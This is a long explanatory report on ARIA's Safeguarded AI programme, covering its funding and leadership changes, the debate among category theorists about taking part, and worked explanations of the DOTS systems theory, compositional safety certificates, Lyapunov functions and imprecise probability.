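In August 2025, about 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol (Baez, 2025, *Safeguarded AI Meeting*). Topos showed them how to build models in CatColab, its modelling software. In a comment on Baez's post, Capucci wrote that the category theorists' task was to build a toolkit for modelling and verification from parts that mostly existed already, such as automatic model checkers, languages for probability and earlier theories of how systems compose. "The innovative part is mostly in doing all of it at once," Capucci wrote.

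Many teams were designing formalisms, and Myers was supposed to integrate them all, which Baez thought would be a huge job. Ten formalisms, for example, would make 45 pairs, and each pair would need an agreed connection unless one framework covered everything.

By November the plan was smaller. About 60 people met in Edinburgh for a week. According to Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's own blog, Dalrymple had recently cut all but a few teams off from the main project, and they could "now do whatever they want". Three parts remained:

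- The "categorical core" is software for programming with the concepts of category theory. Hadzihasanovic was to build it with Owen Lynch and two others, and it became alifib, a language whose programs are diagrams.
- DOTS, the double operadic theory of systems, is Myers's framework for building systems out of smaller ones.
- Example applications would test the other two. Master was to build one of them, on coloured Petri nets.

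By September 2026, Myers, Sophie Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others were to write a 300-page "thesis" on how it all worked. This was the reference definition, and in its 2024 call ARIA had wanted a single lead author for it.

Baez was not part of the programme. He had spoken to people in it, though "not enough" by his own account, and apologised in advance for errors. His report fits the timetable in the call, under which the teams would explore until September 2025 and then converge on one solution. However, the three parts he described include nothing specifically about probability, which was central to the call. Probability may have come in through the example applications, since he did not know what all of them were.

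### The money moves to tooling

ARIA explained a bigger change on 28 November 2025, about a week after Baez's post. It had stopped a competition for £18 million shortly before full proposals were due. The money was meant for a non-profit body that would train AI systems to do the programme's work, such as writing world models and finding proofs. In a first phase, ARIA had already paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing their proposals.

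Dalrymple explained in an interview that every frontier model released over the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He now expected the models to gain most of the necessary skills anyway, so he thought ARIA would probably have picked no winner. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, asked why they did not stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple's prediction about the models' skills has held up well so far, as Claude's proofs about open-source libraries show.

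The £18 million went to tooling instead. The May 2026 thesis says it allowed a wider scope and faster delivery, but ARIA does not break the sum down by part. The programme put more money into tools while, on Baez's account, asking fewer theorists to fit their work together. These changes are compatible because tooling includes software, interfaces and theory. The call had estimated the whole second phase of the theory track at £1.9 million, so the £18 million is not evidence of a large increase for mathematics.

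ARIA then shifted its focus from physical applications to cybersecurity. It had originally planned to show that AI could run a power grid or a supply chain with a guarantee, and so persuade the world to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. This plan assumed that developers might not make dangerous models openly available. By early 2026 ARIA considered that assumption false. It dropped a planned second call for physical applications and let the existing projects finish. In the May thesis, ARIA added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that it would concentrate on making society more resilient.

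There were also practical reasons for the choice. Feedback comes faster in information technology than in physical engineering, and Dalrymple wanted results sooner because he expected AI to change society sooner. Connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once ran over dedicated wires now run over the internet, where AI gives more people the means to attack them. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He could cite HACMS as a precedent, an American defence programme that had used formal proof to make software meaningfully more secure. Kathleen Fisher, who was about to become ARIA's chief executive, had led it a decade earlier.

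### A new director

Dalrymple gave up the directorship in early 2026, most likely between February and April, and became the programme's technical adviser. ARIA has not published an exact date. Fisher took over as chief executive in February, according to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), and she interviewed Dalrymple and Ammann about the transition. On 30 April, ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) described the handover as recent.

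ARIA's official explanation for Dalrymple's departure is that its directors serve short terms. They usually stay three years, with a possible extension of two, because ARIA thinks a deadline makes people bolder, and Dalrymple had served almost three. ARIA says he decided to move after launching the programme and establishing its technical foundations, and it has given no sign of a dispute. Ammann had in effect been running the programme alongside him. Before joining ARIA she co-founded and led an organisation called Principles of Intelligence, according to her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

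ARIA told the tooling teams that the handover would not affect their contracts, funding or objectives. Ammann's thesis followed in May, with tooling fully funded and the programme due to end in late 2027.

Since then the new money has gone to cybersecurity, and ARIA lists the theory call as archived. ARIA has announced eight projects worth £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The average project costs £2.75 million, nearly as much as the whole theory track in its first year. A further call is for teams that build security-critical software and prove its key properties. ARIA offers roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and successful applicants will work in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks what they build. ARIA accepts applications at any time, reviews them in quarterly batches and may make no awards in some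 quarters.

This weakens the link between the theory and its intended users. Under the 2024 plan, the applications teams would have supplied the theorists with test problems. In the May thesis, ARIA asks applications teams to apply "current capability" and describes tooling as a long-term bet. A team that proves a piece of Android code correct can use an existing proof assistant, and ARIA does not mention the language in its summary of the open call. If the language would be useful to these teams, they have little time to find out before late 2027. Ammann has left open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027, perhaps beyond cybersecurity.

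### Active and closed

In August 2026 ARIA labelled 15 of the 22 theory projects active and seven closed. Its *Funded projects* page showed no change in September for the first 18 projects listed. These labels are hard to reconcile with Baez's report that Dalrymple had cut off "all but a few", unless the labels and the report refer to different things.

ARIA's "active" label and Baez's account are probably compatible. ARIA does not explain its labels, but an active project presumably still has a contract. Baez was describing which teams' work would go into the common framework. He said the others could do as they liked, which sounds more like release from a shared plan than loss of a grant. If so, a team could be active for months without contributing to the reference definition. Kavvos's change of title from Kripke semantics to event structures would fit this freedom, though he may have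 had other reasons.

Master's case shows that "closed" is not much more informative. Her project with Mihejevs on a type theory for categories is one of the seven that closed, but her work for the programme continued. Azimuth named her as the builder of one of the example applications that remained in the main plan. "Closed" could mean that a team finished what it promised or that ARIA chose not to renew it, and it does not indicate the quality of the results.

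Three of the five projects on probability have closed, as have two of the four on concurrency and two of the three on tools, while all ten on general theories, logics and certificates remain active. This is roughly what one would expect if ARIA had kept the people who work on the framework and on checking, and dropped some of those who supplied particular kinds of model. But the numbers are small, and sorting the projects differently would change them.

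### Whether mathematicians should join

Baez chose to stay out of the programme, although it uses some of his mathematics. In his February 2025 post he wrote that applied category theorists were flocking to AI "because that's where the money is". He dislikes fashionable topics, and he thought AI was mainly making rich and powerful people richer and more powerful. As a cautionary tale, he described Symbolica, an AI company that raised $30 million after its researchers proposed an approach based on category theory. It hired several category theorists, but the founder was never fully convinced by the approach and fired some of them after continued disagreements. Non-disclosure agreements now keep them quiet.

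ARIA, a public funder rather than a start-up, also drew suspicion. In the comments, the mathematician Tom Leinster said its emails were full of management-speak and that it seemed to have links with the military and intelligence world. Corfield, who was already working on his ARIA project, replied that he had seen no cause for concern and that it had largely been "great fun" to talk with so many people who think in categories.

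Baez was more torn about Safeguarded AI than about the industry. He was glad that ARIA was paying category theorists to work on safety rather than on making AI more powerful, but he pointed out in the August discussion that they had other choices, including staying away from AI altogether. He described three courses for mathematicians: do powerful applied work and try to steer it towards good uses, avoid such work if the possible harm is large, or develop it and let history decide. He rejected the third as wilfully evading responsibility and wavered between the other two. Working only on something harmless and beautiful, such as the mathematics of music, also seemed to him like shirking.

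Capucci answered that the programme was really "next-gen control theory". He argued that many industrial processes are badly inefficient, and that much of the move to clean energy depends on balancing electricity grids better, which human experts mostly do now. He accepted that people could misuse the results, since category theorists work so abstractly that they cannot rule out harmful uses of anything they produce. But he said that retreating to an ivory tower would waste the privilege and resources society had given them. He thought the best they could do was to present their work in ways that encouraged good applications, and to be politically active.

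Baez and Capucci agree on more than their tone suggests, since both think mathematicians cannot control how their abstract work is used. Baez developed a method for describing systems with open connections, which his team uses to model epidemics. The same method helped to inspire DOTS, so his work influenced the programme even though he refused to join it. This somewhat supports Capucci's view that abstaining achieves little, though it does not show that taking part achieves more.

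Capucci's case has become harder to make because his main example was the electricity grid, and ARIA has since abandoned its planned second call for projects of that kind, though grid balancing is still among its long-term aims. Another commenter, Colin Rust, had warned that techniques meant for safety may end up making AI more capable. Three months later Dalrymple presented something close to this as an advantage. He said ARIA will release its tools openly so that AI companies can train their next models on them, and called this a "win-win" because models that are better at proofs will make the tools more valuable. Whether this is good or bad depends on whether skill at formal proof stays useful mainly for checking things, and mathematicians who join the theory track have no say over that.

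Baez lived a ten-minute walk from the November meeting in Edinburgh but did not take part. He arranged to see Myers the next day. Myers wanted to talk about octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and their possible role in particle physics, the subject that interests Baez most these days.

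## DOTS, a general theory of systems made of parts

Myers was meant to unite the other teams' formalisms within DOTS, the double operadic theory of systems. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, gave the first full account of it, and ARIA paid for the work. They don't define a system, because people who work on different problems need different definitions. They list the questions that any definition has to settle, and call a set of answers a *systems theory*:

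- What is a system?
- What is its interface, the part that the outside world can see or act on?
- In what ways can interfaces interact?
- How does an interaction turn several systems into one?
- What is a map from one system to another, and from one interface to another?
- When do maps between the parts combine into a map between the wholes?

Earlier theories had good answers to the first four questions, and DOTS exists mainly because of the last two.

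### A room and a thermostat

A room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. A thermostat switches the heater on if it has just read 18 degrees or below, switches it off at 20 or above, and otherwise leaves it as it is.

Both are *Moore machines*. A Moore machine has a set of states, an update function u that takes a state and an input to the next state, and a readout function that turns each state into an output. Its interface is the pair (inputs, outputs). The room's state is its temperature t, its input is the heater setting h, and it outputs t. The thermostat's state is h, its input is t, and it outputs h:

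u_room(t, on) = t + 1, and u_room(t, off) = t − 1

u_thermostat(h, t) = on if t ≤ 18, off if t ≥ 20, and h otherwise

An interaction between Moore machines is a *lens*, which is a pair of functions. One picks out what the whole shows to the outside from the outputs of the parts. The other sets each part's input, using the parts' outputs and any input from outside. The heated room takes no outside input and shows only its temperature, so its lens is

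outward: (t, h) ↦ t

inward: (t, h) ↦ (h, t)

The inward function passes the thermostat's heater setting to the room and the room's temperature to the thermostat. The lens describes only the wiring, not the 18, the 20 or the one-degree steps, so it fits any room and thermostat with these interfaces.

Applying the lens to the two machines produces a third, whose states are pairs (t, h). Both parts update at once, each using what the other showed at the start of the step. Started at 18 with the heater on, the composite runs as follows:

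| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Heater | on | on | on | off | off | off | off | on |

At step 8 the temperature is back at 18 with the heater on. It overshoots to 21 because the heater is still on during the step when the thermostat reads 20, and it undershoots to 17 because the heater is still off during the step when the thermostat reads 18.

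The table is also a map between systems, from a clock to the heated room. The clock has eight states, 0 to 7. It moves on by one at each tick, returns from 7 to 0, and shows its state. The map sends each clock state k to the state s(k) of the room and thermostat in column k of the table, and each number on the clock's face to a temperature. Ticking the clock and then applying s must give the same result as applying s and then running the composite for one step, so s(k + 1) = u(s(k)). The temperature assigned to k must also be the one that the composite shows in state s(k). Checking the whole map takes eight small calculations.

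So saying that the heated room repeats every eight steps is the same as saying that this map exists. A four-step clock has no map into the heated room, because no state recurs after four steps. A sixteen-step clock has one, which goes round the loop twice. A one-state clock has none, because the map would pick out a steady state and the temperature always changes. Libkind and Myers use a clock that runs through all the whole numbers, so its maps into a system are the system's runs, repeating or not. For differential equations, their clock is the equation dt/dt = 1, and the maps out of it are the solutions.

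### Why earlier theories lacked such maps

An *operad* is a collection of operations that each take several inputs and return one output, where the output of one operation can be an input to another. In the operadic approach to systems, the operations are wiring diagrams like the lens above. Each interface has a set of systems with that interface, and a wiring diagram takes one system from each of several sets and returns a system in another. A plain set contains no arrows, so it cannot include maps between systems. Baez and others replaced the sets with categories, which allows maps between systems that share an interface. The eight-step clock shows a number from 0 to 7 and the heated room shows a temperature, so their interfaces differ and the run in the table is still not a map.

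The other main approach treats a system as an arrow in a category, running from an input interface to an output interface. Systems then compose in sequence and side by side, like boxes in a string diagram. This suits an amplifier, but a length of pipe has two ends and neither is the input. Later researchers added maps between systems here too, and the mathematician Kenny Courser's thesis allowed maps between systems with different interfaces. However, every system still needed an input side and an output side, and the wiring did not exist separately from the systems it joined, so nobody could study the lens for the heated room on its own.

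DOTS combines the separate wiring diagrams of the operadic approach with the flexible maps of Courser's approach in a *double category*, which has objects, two kinds of arrow (*tight* and *loose*) and squares that relate them. Corfield (2025), in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, uses a standard example in which the objects are sets, the tight arrows are functions and the loose arrows are relations. Suppose R is a relation from X to Y, S is a relation from X′ to Y′, and f and g are functions from X to X′ and from Y to Y′. A square joins these four arrows if, whenever R relates x to y, S relates f(x) to g(y).

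The village tank fits this pattern. R relates each of the eleven water levels to the levels it can turn into within an hour. f and g both sort the levels into "empty", "low" and "fine", and S relates each of these groups to the groups it can turn into. The square exists if the grouped model allows every change that the detailed model allows, which is ARIA's definition of a sound abstraction. Squares can also be combined. Placing two copies side by side shows that the grouping is still sound over two hours, and a second square underneath can group the levels more coarsely.

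In DOTS, the objects are interfaces, the loose arrows are interactions, and the tight arrows are maps between interfaces. A system is a loose arrow from a blank starting object to the system's interface. Composing a system with an interaction gives another loose arrow from the blank object, which is another system, so wiring parts together is ordinary composition of arrows. A map between systems is a square. In Corfield's summary, the loose direction is for composition and the tight direction is for behaviour.

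Squares also resolve the sixth question. Suppose an engineer replaces the room with a more detailed model that also records humidity. Forgetting the humidity is a map from the detailed room to the simple one. Placing this map next to the wiring gives a second map, from the detailed heated room to the simple heated room. A run of the detailed heated room is a map from a clock, and following it with this second map gives a run of the simple heated room. The engineer therefore doesn't have to compare the two heated rooms from scratch.

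Tight arrows compose exactly, but loose arrows compose only up to a renaming. Gluing three diagrams together in two different orders, for example, can give results that differ only in the labels on their junctions. In a 2021 paper Myers treated such compositions as exact. Libkind and Myers then avoided the problem with another construction. Lambert, Myers and Patterson (2026), in *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations*, concede the mistake and develop the tool that Myers should have used in 2021. They also build translations in both directions between the two constructions, and conjecture that each translation undoes the other.

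### Modules and doctrines

Libkind and Myers call a complete set of answers to the six questions, in this form, a *module of systems*. The formal name is a symmetric monoidal loose right module over a symmetric monoidal double category. "Module" comes from algebra, where numbers act on vectors by scaling them. Here interactions act on systems by wiring them together. "Symmetric monoidal" means that systems, interfaces and interactions can all stand side by side without touching. A module therefore consists of

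- a double category of interfaces and interactions,
- a category of systems and the maps between them,
- a rule that gives each system its interface and each system map its interface map, and
- the action by which an interaction turns systems into a new system.

One of the laws requires that wiring together the parts of a heated room, and then wiring the room into a building, give the same result, up to renaming, as wiring everything with one larger diagram.

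A *doctrine* is a recipe that produces a whole family of modules from a small amount of mathematical data, which avoids the slow work of proving the laws separately for every modelling language. The recipe must also turn maps between pieces of data into maps between modules, which Libkind and Myers use to obtain translations that respect wiring. Euler's method gives one such translation. It replaces a differential equation with a machine that moves in small steps, where the new state is the old state plus the step size times the rate of change. Myers had shown that this is a map of the right kind, so applying the method to each part and then wiring the parts together gives the same machine as wiring them first and then applying the method. Libkind and Myers expect the more accurate Runge–Kutta method to fit too, but do not prove it.

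They give three main doctrines.

*Port-plugging* is for diagrams that join by gluing. It requires a category of diagrams in which gluing is possible and a choice of which parts may serve as ports. For example, an epidemic can be drawn as an ordinary Petri net. In one diagram, a susceptible person and an infected person become two infected people, and in another, an infected person becomes a recovered one. Gluing the two at "infected" gives the textbook model of an epidemic. One map from this model merges "recovered" with "susceptible", giving a model in which people can catch the disease again. Another map places the textbook model inside a larger one that also counts deaths.

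In *variable sharing*, a system is a space of possible behaviours together with the variables it exposes. Wiring two systems together keeps only the pairs of behaviours that agree on the shared variables. The control theorist Jan Willems developed this view, which does not require dividing variables into inputs and outputs. ARIA's two tanks on one pipe are an example.

*Generalised Moore machines* cover systems with a state that changes in response to inputs. Libkind and Myers call the data for this doctrine a *tangency*. It specifies what counts as a space of states, what inputs a system may accept given what it is showing, and what changes are possible from each state. The last item has the largest effect:

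| What a state can do next | Resulting kind of system |
|---|---|
| Move to one next state | Ordinary Moore machine, such as the thermostat |
| Move to any of a set of states | Nondeterministic machine |
| Move according to a probability distribution | Markov decision process whose state is only partly visible |
| Move with a certain velocity | Differential equation with inputs |

Translations also exist within this family. One replaces a probability distribution with the set of outcomes it allows, so "the tank rises with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1" becomes "the tank rises or falls". Libkind and Myers point out that their recipe turns this translation into a theorem relating wired-up probabilistic machines to wired-up nondeterministic ones.

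When the probabilistic machines run side by side, their probabilities are multiplied, which assumes that they are independent. If the water level in each of ten tanks has a 0.1 chance of falling in a given hour, the model puts the chance that all ten fall at one in ten billion. On a hot day, when every village uses more water, the real chance is far higher. A modeller can represent this by adding the weather as another machine and wiring it to all ten tanks, but if the modeller forgets, the mathematics will not reveal the omission.

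The recipes also permit too much. A legal "interaction" between two Petri nets may contain a third Petri net, and a lens may perform any calculation on the signals that pass through it. Libkind and Myers therefore restrict the interactions to those that someone can build from the types of wire alone, which are the familiar wiring diagrams. A designer can then add particular boxes back, such as a one-step delay. The restriction should help human auditors, because something labelled as wiring could otherwise hide a mechanism.

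### What a compositionality theorem gives

A compositionality theorem proves that facts of some kind carry over from the parts to the whole. For runs of Moore machines, this holds in both directions. Given the settings on, on, on, off, off, off, off, on, the room moves through the temperatures 18, 19, 20, 21, 20, 19, 18, 17. Given those temperatures, the thermostat produces those settings. Two people could check these facts separately. Because each machine's outputs are the other's inputs, the two runs together make a run of the heated room, and every run of the heated room splits into a matching pair like this.

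Other facts about a part do not carry over to the whole. With suitable settings, the room alone can reach any temperature, but the heated room, started at 18 with the heater on, never leaves the range from 17 to 21. Libkind and Myers accept that the whole sometimes cannot be fully explained in terms of its parts, and they advise deriving what one can and studying the difference. Corfield adds that some functors in DOTS are "lax", meaning that they compare the two sides in one direction only, and that the laxness measures how far the behaviour of the whole departs from that of the parts.

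For safety, the standard technique is *assume-guarantee reasoning*, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1980s. A proof about one part assumes something about its inputs and guarantees something about its outputs. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, fit the technique into DOTS. Both held ARIA grants for the work. For a Moore machine, let φ say which states are safe, α which inputs the proof assumes, and γ which outputs it guarantees. A certificate consists of proofs of two statements:

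if φ(s) and α(i), then φ(u(s, i))

if φ(s), then γ(readout of s)

So a machine that starts in a safe state stays safe as long as its inputs meet the assumption. Capucci and Myers noticed that these two statements have the same form as the update and readout functions of a Moore machine. A machine with a certificate is a Moore machine built from sets that carry a predicate instead of plain sets, and the existing rules for wiring apply to it.

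The wiring needs a certificate too. The parts' guarantees, together with what the whole system assumes about its surroundings, must imply every part's assumption. The parts' guarantees must also imply the whole system's guarantee. If the wiring and all the parts have certificates, so does the whole system.

Suppose a cupboard opens off the heated room and its temperature moves one degree per step towards the room's. Its certificate assumes the room is between 17 and 21 degrees, and guarantees that the cupboard stays in that range if it starts there. The heated room guarantees the same range, so the wiring passes. If an engineer later replaces the heating system with one that keeps the room in that range, the cupboard's proof needs no change. This is the kind of small repair that ARIA wanted from version control.

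However, the rule fails for the heated room. Its conclusion always has the form "the room's state is in set A and the thermostat's state is in set B", with every combination allowed. The run in the table uses all five temperatures and both settings, so A must contain 17 to 21 and B must contain on and off. That allows 21 degrees with the heater on, which leads to 22 degrees. A must then contain 22, which with the heater on leads to 23, and so on. Separate certificates for the room and the thermostat therefore cannot give any upper limit on the temperature.

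Dividing the proof along the same lines as the system does not work for the thermostat. A proof that treats the whole loop as one system is easy. The safe states are 17 to 20 degrees with the heater on and 18 to 21 degrees with it off, and each of these eight states leads to another of the eight. But feedback loops are common in control engineering, and two large models in a loop have too many joint states for anyone to list.

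Capucci and Myers's second rule concerns maps. If a detailed system has a map to a simple system, the detailed system inherits any certificate the simple one has. The room with humidity therefore inherits any certificate for the room without it.

### Lyapunov functions

Yes-or-no predicates are awkward for differential equations, where engineers often want to know whether a system settles down after a disturbance. Engineers can show that it does, without solving the equation, by finding a *Lyapunov function*. This function gives each state a number that is zero only at the resting point and falls along every path, as the energy of a swinging pendulum with friction does. Corfield describes it as a map from the system to a simpler, stable one, whereas a run is a map into the system.

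Systems with inputs need a weaker condition, because a disturbance can push the number up. Suppose the state x changes at rate f(x, a), where a is the input, and the system rests at x = 0 when a = 0. The function φ must be differentiable, and zero only at x = 0. There must also be two functions κ₁ and κ₂, both starting at zero and strictly increasing, such that for every x and a

rate of change of φ ≤ κ₁(|a|) − κ₂(φ(x))

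Such a φ exists exactly when the system is *locally input-to-state stable*, by a theorem of the control theorist Eduardo Sontag. Roughly, this means that a path starting near the resting point ends up within a distance of it that depends on how large the inputs are. For the property to hold from any starting point, φ must also grow without limit as x moves away from the resting point.

Capucci and Myers's main result is that these functions combine by assume-guarantee reasoning, with numbers in place of predicates. "Implies" becomes "is at least as large as", and "and" becomes addition. Because the wiring condition rarely holds exactly, they allow a *slack*, a function that sets how much of the parts' guarantees can be used in the wiring to cover the parts' assumptions. Slacks add up when diagrams are joined. The composite system is stable if two conditions hold. First, the assumption at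 its outer interface must depend only on the outside input, not on the system's current output. Second, v − λ(v), where λ is the total slack, must start at zero and increase strictly and without limit as v grows.

Two rooms in a row show why the second condition matters. Let x be the first room's distance from its target temperature, changing at rate −x + a, where a is a disturbance from outside. Let y be the same for a second room, which the first room disturbs, so that y changes at rate −y + x. Since 2xa is never more than x² + a²,

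rate of change of x² = −2x² + 2xa ≤ a² − x²

and in the same way the rate of change of y² is at most x² − y². Adding the two gives a² − y². The x² has cancelled, which means that the wiring has spent all the slack and the condition fails, even though the two rooms are in fact stable. Halving the second function repairs this. The rate of change of ½y² is at most ½x² − ½y², so for W = x² + ½y²

rate of change of W ≤ a² − ½x² − ½y² ≤ a² − ½W

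If the disturbance never exceeds one degree, W settles to 2 or less, so in the long run the first room stays within about 1.4 degrees of its target and the second within 2. The true limits are one degree for each, so the certificate is valid but loose. Someone also had to choose the factor of a half in W.

Capucci and Myers work through a chain of this kind. Control theorists already knew that such chains are stable, but this argument is new in using the same wiring diagrams as the rest of DOTS. The rule for maps also carries over, provided the map sends no other state to the resting point.

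Their general theorem about certificates does not cover Lyapunov functions, so they had to build this case by hand. They study only the algebra and leave software that would use it to later work. They also want to extend the method to claims with probabilities. The certificates they have in mind are similar to the village tank's danger score. ARIA's basic specification is a limit on the probability of harm, so this extension matters more to the programme than the Lyapunov result.

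### Flavoured Petri nets

The doctrines of 2025 treat a Petri net as a diagram of which tokens go in and out of each transition, leaving out how long anything takes and what a token carries. Nets used in practice add such details in many ways. In an August 2025 talk, *Composing “flavoured” Petri nets*, Myers announced a doctrine that would cover them together. Two weeks later he spoke in Oxford on *Compositionality of Flavoured Petri Nets*. In a flavoured net, the places and transitions carry extra data, and the choice of a symmetric monoidal double category determines what data they may carry and what the net means. For example, one flavour might attach a fuel level to each lorry and a random delay to each journey. Myers also described a way to nest such nets.

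This is one of the more useful parts of DOTS for ARIA, because ARIA had called for nets with random delays, continuous change and sudden jumps. If the doctrine works as Myers describes, a new kind of net would need a new choice of double category but no new theory of composition. The 2025 paper works out the other doctrines in full but does not include this one.

### Gaps in the theory

Although "operadic" is in the name, Libkind and Myers work with modules. The double-categorical version of an operad would be more natural, but modules are easier to build. Libkind and Myers leave a formal comparison for later and offer a precise conjecture about when the two agree.

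The difference has since turned out to matter in practice. In an online discussion with Capucci and Chaudhuri (2026), Corfield reported that modules suit systems with one global clock, while systems whose parts keep their own time need algebras for double operads. The heated room depends on a global clock. If its thermostat acts only at every second step and the temperature starts at 18 with the heater on, the range depends on which steps those are. The temperature stays between 17 and 21 if the thermostat acts at even-numbered steps, but swings between 16 and 22 if it acts at odd-numbered steps. The programme has turned to cybersecurity, which involves networks of computers with no common clock.

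A second gap is in connecting models of different kinds, because each module contains only one kind of system. To wire a Petri net to a differential equation, a modeller must first translate both into a module that can hold them. Euler's method shows that such translations can exist, but a doctrine supplies them only between its own theories. Libkind and Myers deliberately kept their definition of a doctrine light and chose not to study how doctrines relate to one another in general. ARIA's original complaint was that specialists could not connect their models, and so far DOTS has given them more of a shared way to describe those models than a set of connections between them.

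Researchers are working to put logic inside the framework. *Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines* (2025) treats a logical formula as a system whose interface is its variables, so wiring two formulas together means sharing variables. For example, joining "t is at most 21" to "c is at most t", and then hiding t, gives "c is at most 21". In *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, an August talk at the Topos Institute, Nachmany (2026) presented a way to build systems theories out of logic. The next steps included stronger logics and worked certificates for particular Moore machines, with a demonstration that each certificate holds exactly when the machine has the property it certifies. Examples about the size of the thermostat were still to come.

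### The reference definition

The 300-page reference definition that Myers and others were to finish by September 2026 does not appear to be public. Searches of the web and of preprints in early December found neither a finished text nor a draft, though a version may be circulating within the programme. In its latest official statement, from May, ARIA wrote that it "aims to deliver" a reference definition but gave no date. Besides the languages' meaning and the library of results, the document is to contain operations for composing models and a structure that software can save and version.

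The papers already published cover part of this. Set against the 2024 call, they leave the following:

| Requirement in the call | What the published DOTS work provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of model | Petri nets, Moore machines, Markov decision processes, differential equations | Doctrines for random differential equations and for hybrid systems |
| Three kinds of uncertainty in one model | Chance and nondeterminism, each in its own theory | A worked theory that combines them and adds partiality |
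| Joining models | Matching at an interface; one model's output sets another's parameters | Switching between modes; joining models of different kinds |
| Comparing models | Exact maps and sound abstractions | Limits on how far two models differ |
| Certificates | Safe sets of states; Lyapunov functions | Limits on probabilities |
| Neural networks | A network can serve as a function inside a machine | Any use of the network's internal structure |
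| Version control | Rules that show which proofs a change affects | A format to store and version |

The right-hand column is long partly because DOTS was never meant to do everything alone. Other teams have worked on several of these items, and the missing document may well include their results. None of these papers fixes a syntax, which is the most serious omission for a language. They explain mathematically what a heated room is, but two programmers could not use them to write files that each other's software would read. The infrastructure teams were supposed to build from the reference definition, and the programme has about a year left.

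## Combining known probabilities with unknown ones

A model of the village tank may need to represent two kinds of uncertainty. An engineer can tell from years of records that the pump outpaces demand nine hours in ten, but has no records of how often an intruder will break into the control system and switch the pump off. The engineer could put that at one chance in a thousand, but the guarantee would then depend on a made-up number. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can assign a single probability. ARIA argued in its 2024 call that probability alone "lacks sufficient epistemological humility". The published work on DOTS handles chance and nondeterminism in separate theories, but ARIA had also funded teams to combine them.

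### Credal sets

If a coin's chance of heads lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, each value p in that range gives one distribution, with heads at p and tails at 1 − p. Together these distributions form a *credal set*, a convex set of distributions that people use when they do not know the right one. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For example, picking the 0.3 coin or the 0.6 coin with equal chances and tossing it is equivalent to tossing a 0.45 coin. Every coin in the set is a weighted average of the two extreme ones, so a computer has to store only those two.

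Every event now has a lower and an upper probability, the smallest and largest values it takes across the set. These are 0.3 and 0.6 for heads, and 0.4 and 0.7 for tails. If a specification requires heads with probability at least 0.4, the coin fails, because its probability of heads might be 0.3.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) uses a classic example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportion, and most people would rather bet on red than on either other colour. No single distribution justifies this preference, because green and blue together have probability 2/3, so at least one of them must be as likely as red. In the credal set, red has probability exactly 1/3 while green and blue each range from 0 to 2/3, so red has the highest guaranteed probability.

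### A coin and a guess

Combining the two kinds of uncertainty is harder than describing either. For example, a fair coin toss might give one heads-or-tails result and an unknown process might choose another.

As with the scheduler in Silva's project, the result depends on whether the process can see the coin. If it cannot see the coin and picks heads with probability q, the chance of a match is 0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5, because the unknown q cancels out. If it can see the coin, it may copy the result every time, pick the opposite every time or do anything in between, so the chance of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

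The difference matters in cybersecurity, where the programme is spending its new money. The coin could be one bit of a secret key, and the process could be an attacker trying to guess it. A language that confused the two cases would treat either a sound key as worthless or a leaked key as safe.

The standard way to combine sets with distributions is the *convex powerset monad*. A monad specifies what a program with some side effect returns and how to run one such program after another. In this monad, the result depends on whether the unknown choice or the coin toss comes first. If the choice comes first, the extreme possibilities are "always heads" and "always tails", and both match the coin half the time. If the coin comes first, the choice can depend on how the coin lands, so there are four extreme possibilities, whose chances of a match are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5.

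The order therefore matters even when neither step uses the other's result, so the monad is not *commutative*. This is a problem for a modelling language because a string diagram doesn't specify an order for boxes on parallel wires. In a large model, different people may also have written components that never communicate, without agreeing on an order.

### Three reasonable laws that clash

Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, wanted a language with these laws:

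- Two steps can change places if neither uses the other's result.
- A step can be left out if nothing uses its result.
- If both branches of an "if" start with the same step, that step can move in front of the "if", as long as the test does not depend on it.

In a language with unnamed unknown choices, these laws cannot all hold. Liell-Cock and Staton prove it with an example about three colours, and the same argument works for the coin and the guess:

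1. Draw an unknown bit x, toss the coin, and answer "yes" if they match. The chance of "yes" is 0.5.
2. By the first law, toss the coin before drawing x.
3. Rewrite the test as an "if". After heads, answer "yes" if x is heads, and after tails, answer "yes" if x is tails. By the third law, draw x inside each branch instead of before the "if".
4. In the tails branch, call the bit y instead of x. Renaming a variable should change nothing.
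5. By the second law, add an unused draw of y to the heads branch and an unused draw of x to the tails branch.
6. By the third law and then the first, move both draws to the front.

The program now draws two unknown bits, x and y, and uses x if the coin lands heads and y if it lands tails. The answer is always "yes" if x is heads and y is tails, and never "yes" if x is tails and y is heads. The chance of "yes" was exactly 0.5 and can now be anything from 0 to 1, although no step was supposed to change the program's meaning.

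The same clash has a short algebraic form. Write t + u for "toss a fair coin, then do t after heads and u after tails", and t ⊕ u for the same thing with an unknown bit. The first law implies

(s ⊕ t) + (u ⊕ v) = (s + u) ⊕ (t + v)

and the second gives t + t = t and t ⊕ t = t. One would also expect the order of the options not to matter, so that t + u = u + t and t ⊕ u = u ⊕ t. But then

t ⊕ u = (t ⊕ u) + (t ⊕ u) = (t ⊕ u) + (u ⊕ t) = (t + u) ⊕ (u + t) = (t + u) ⊕ (t + u) = t + u

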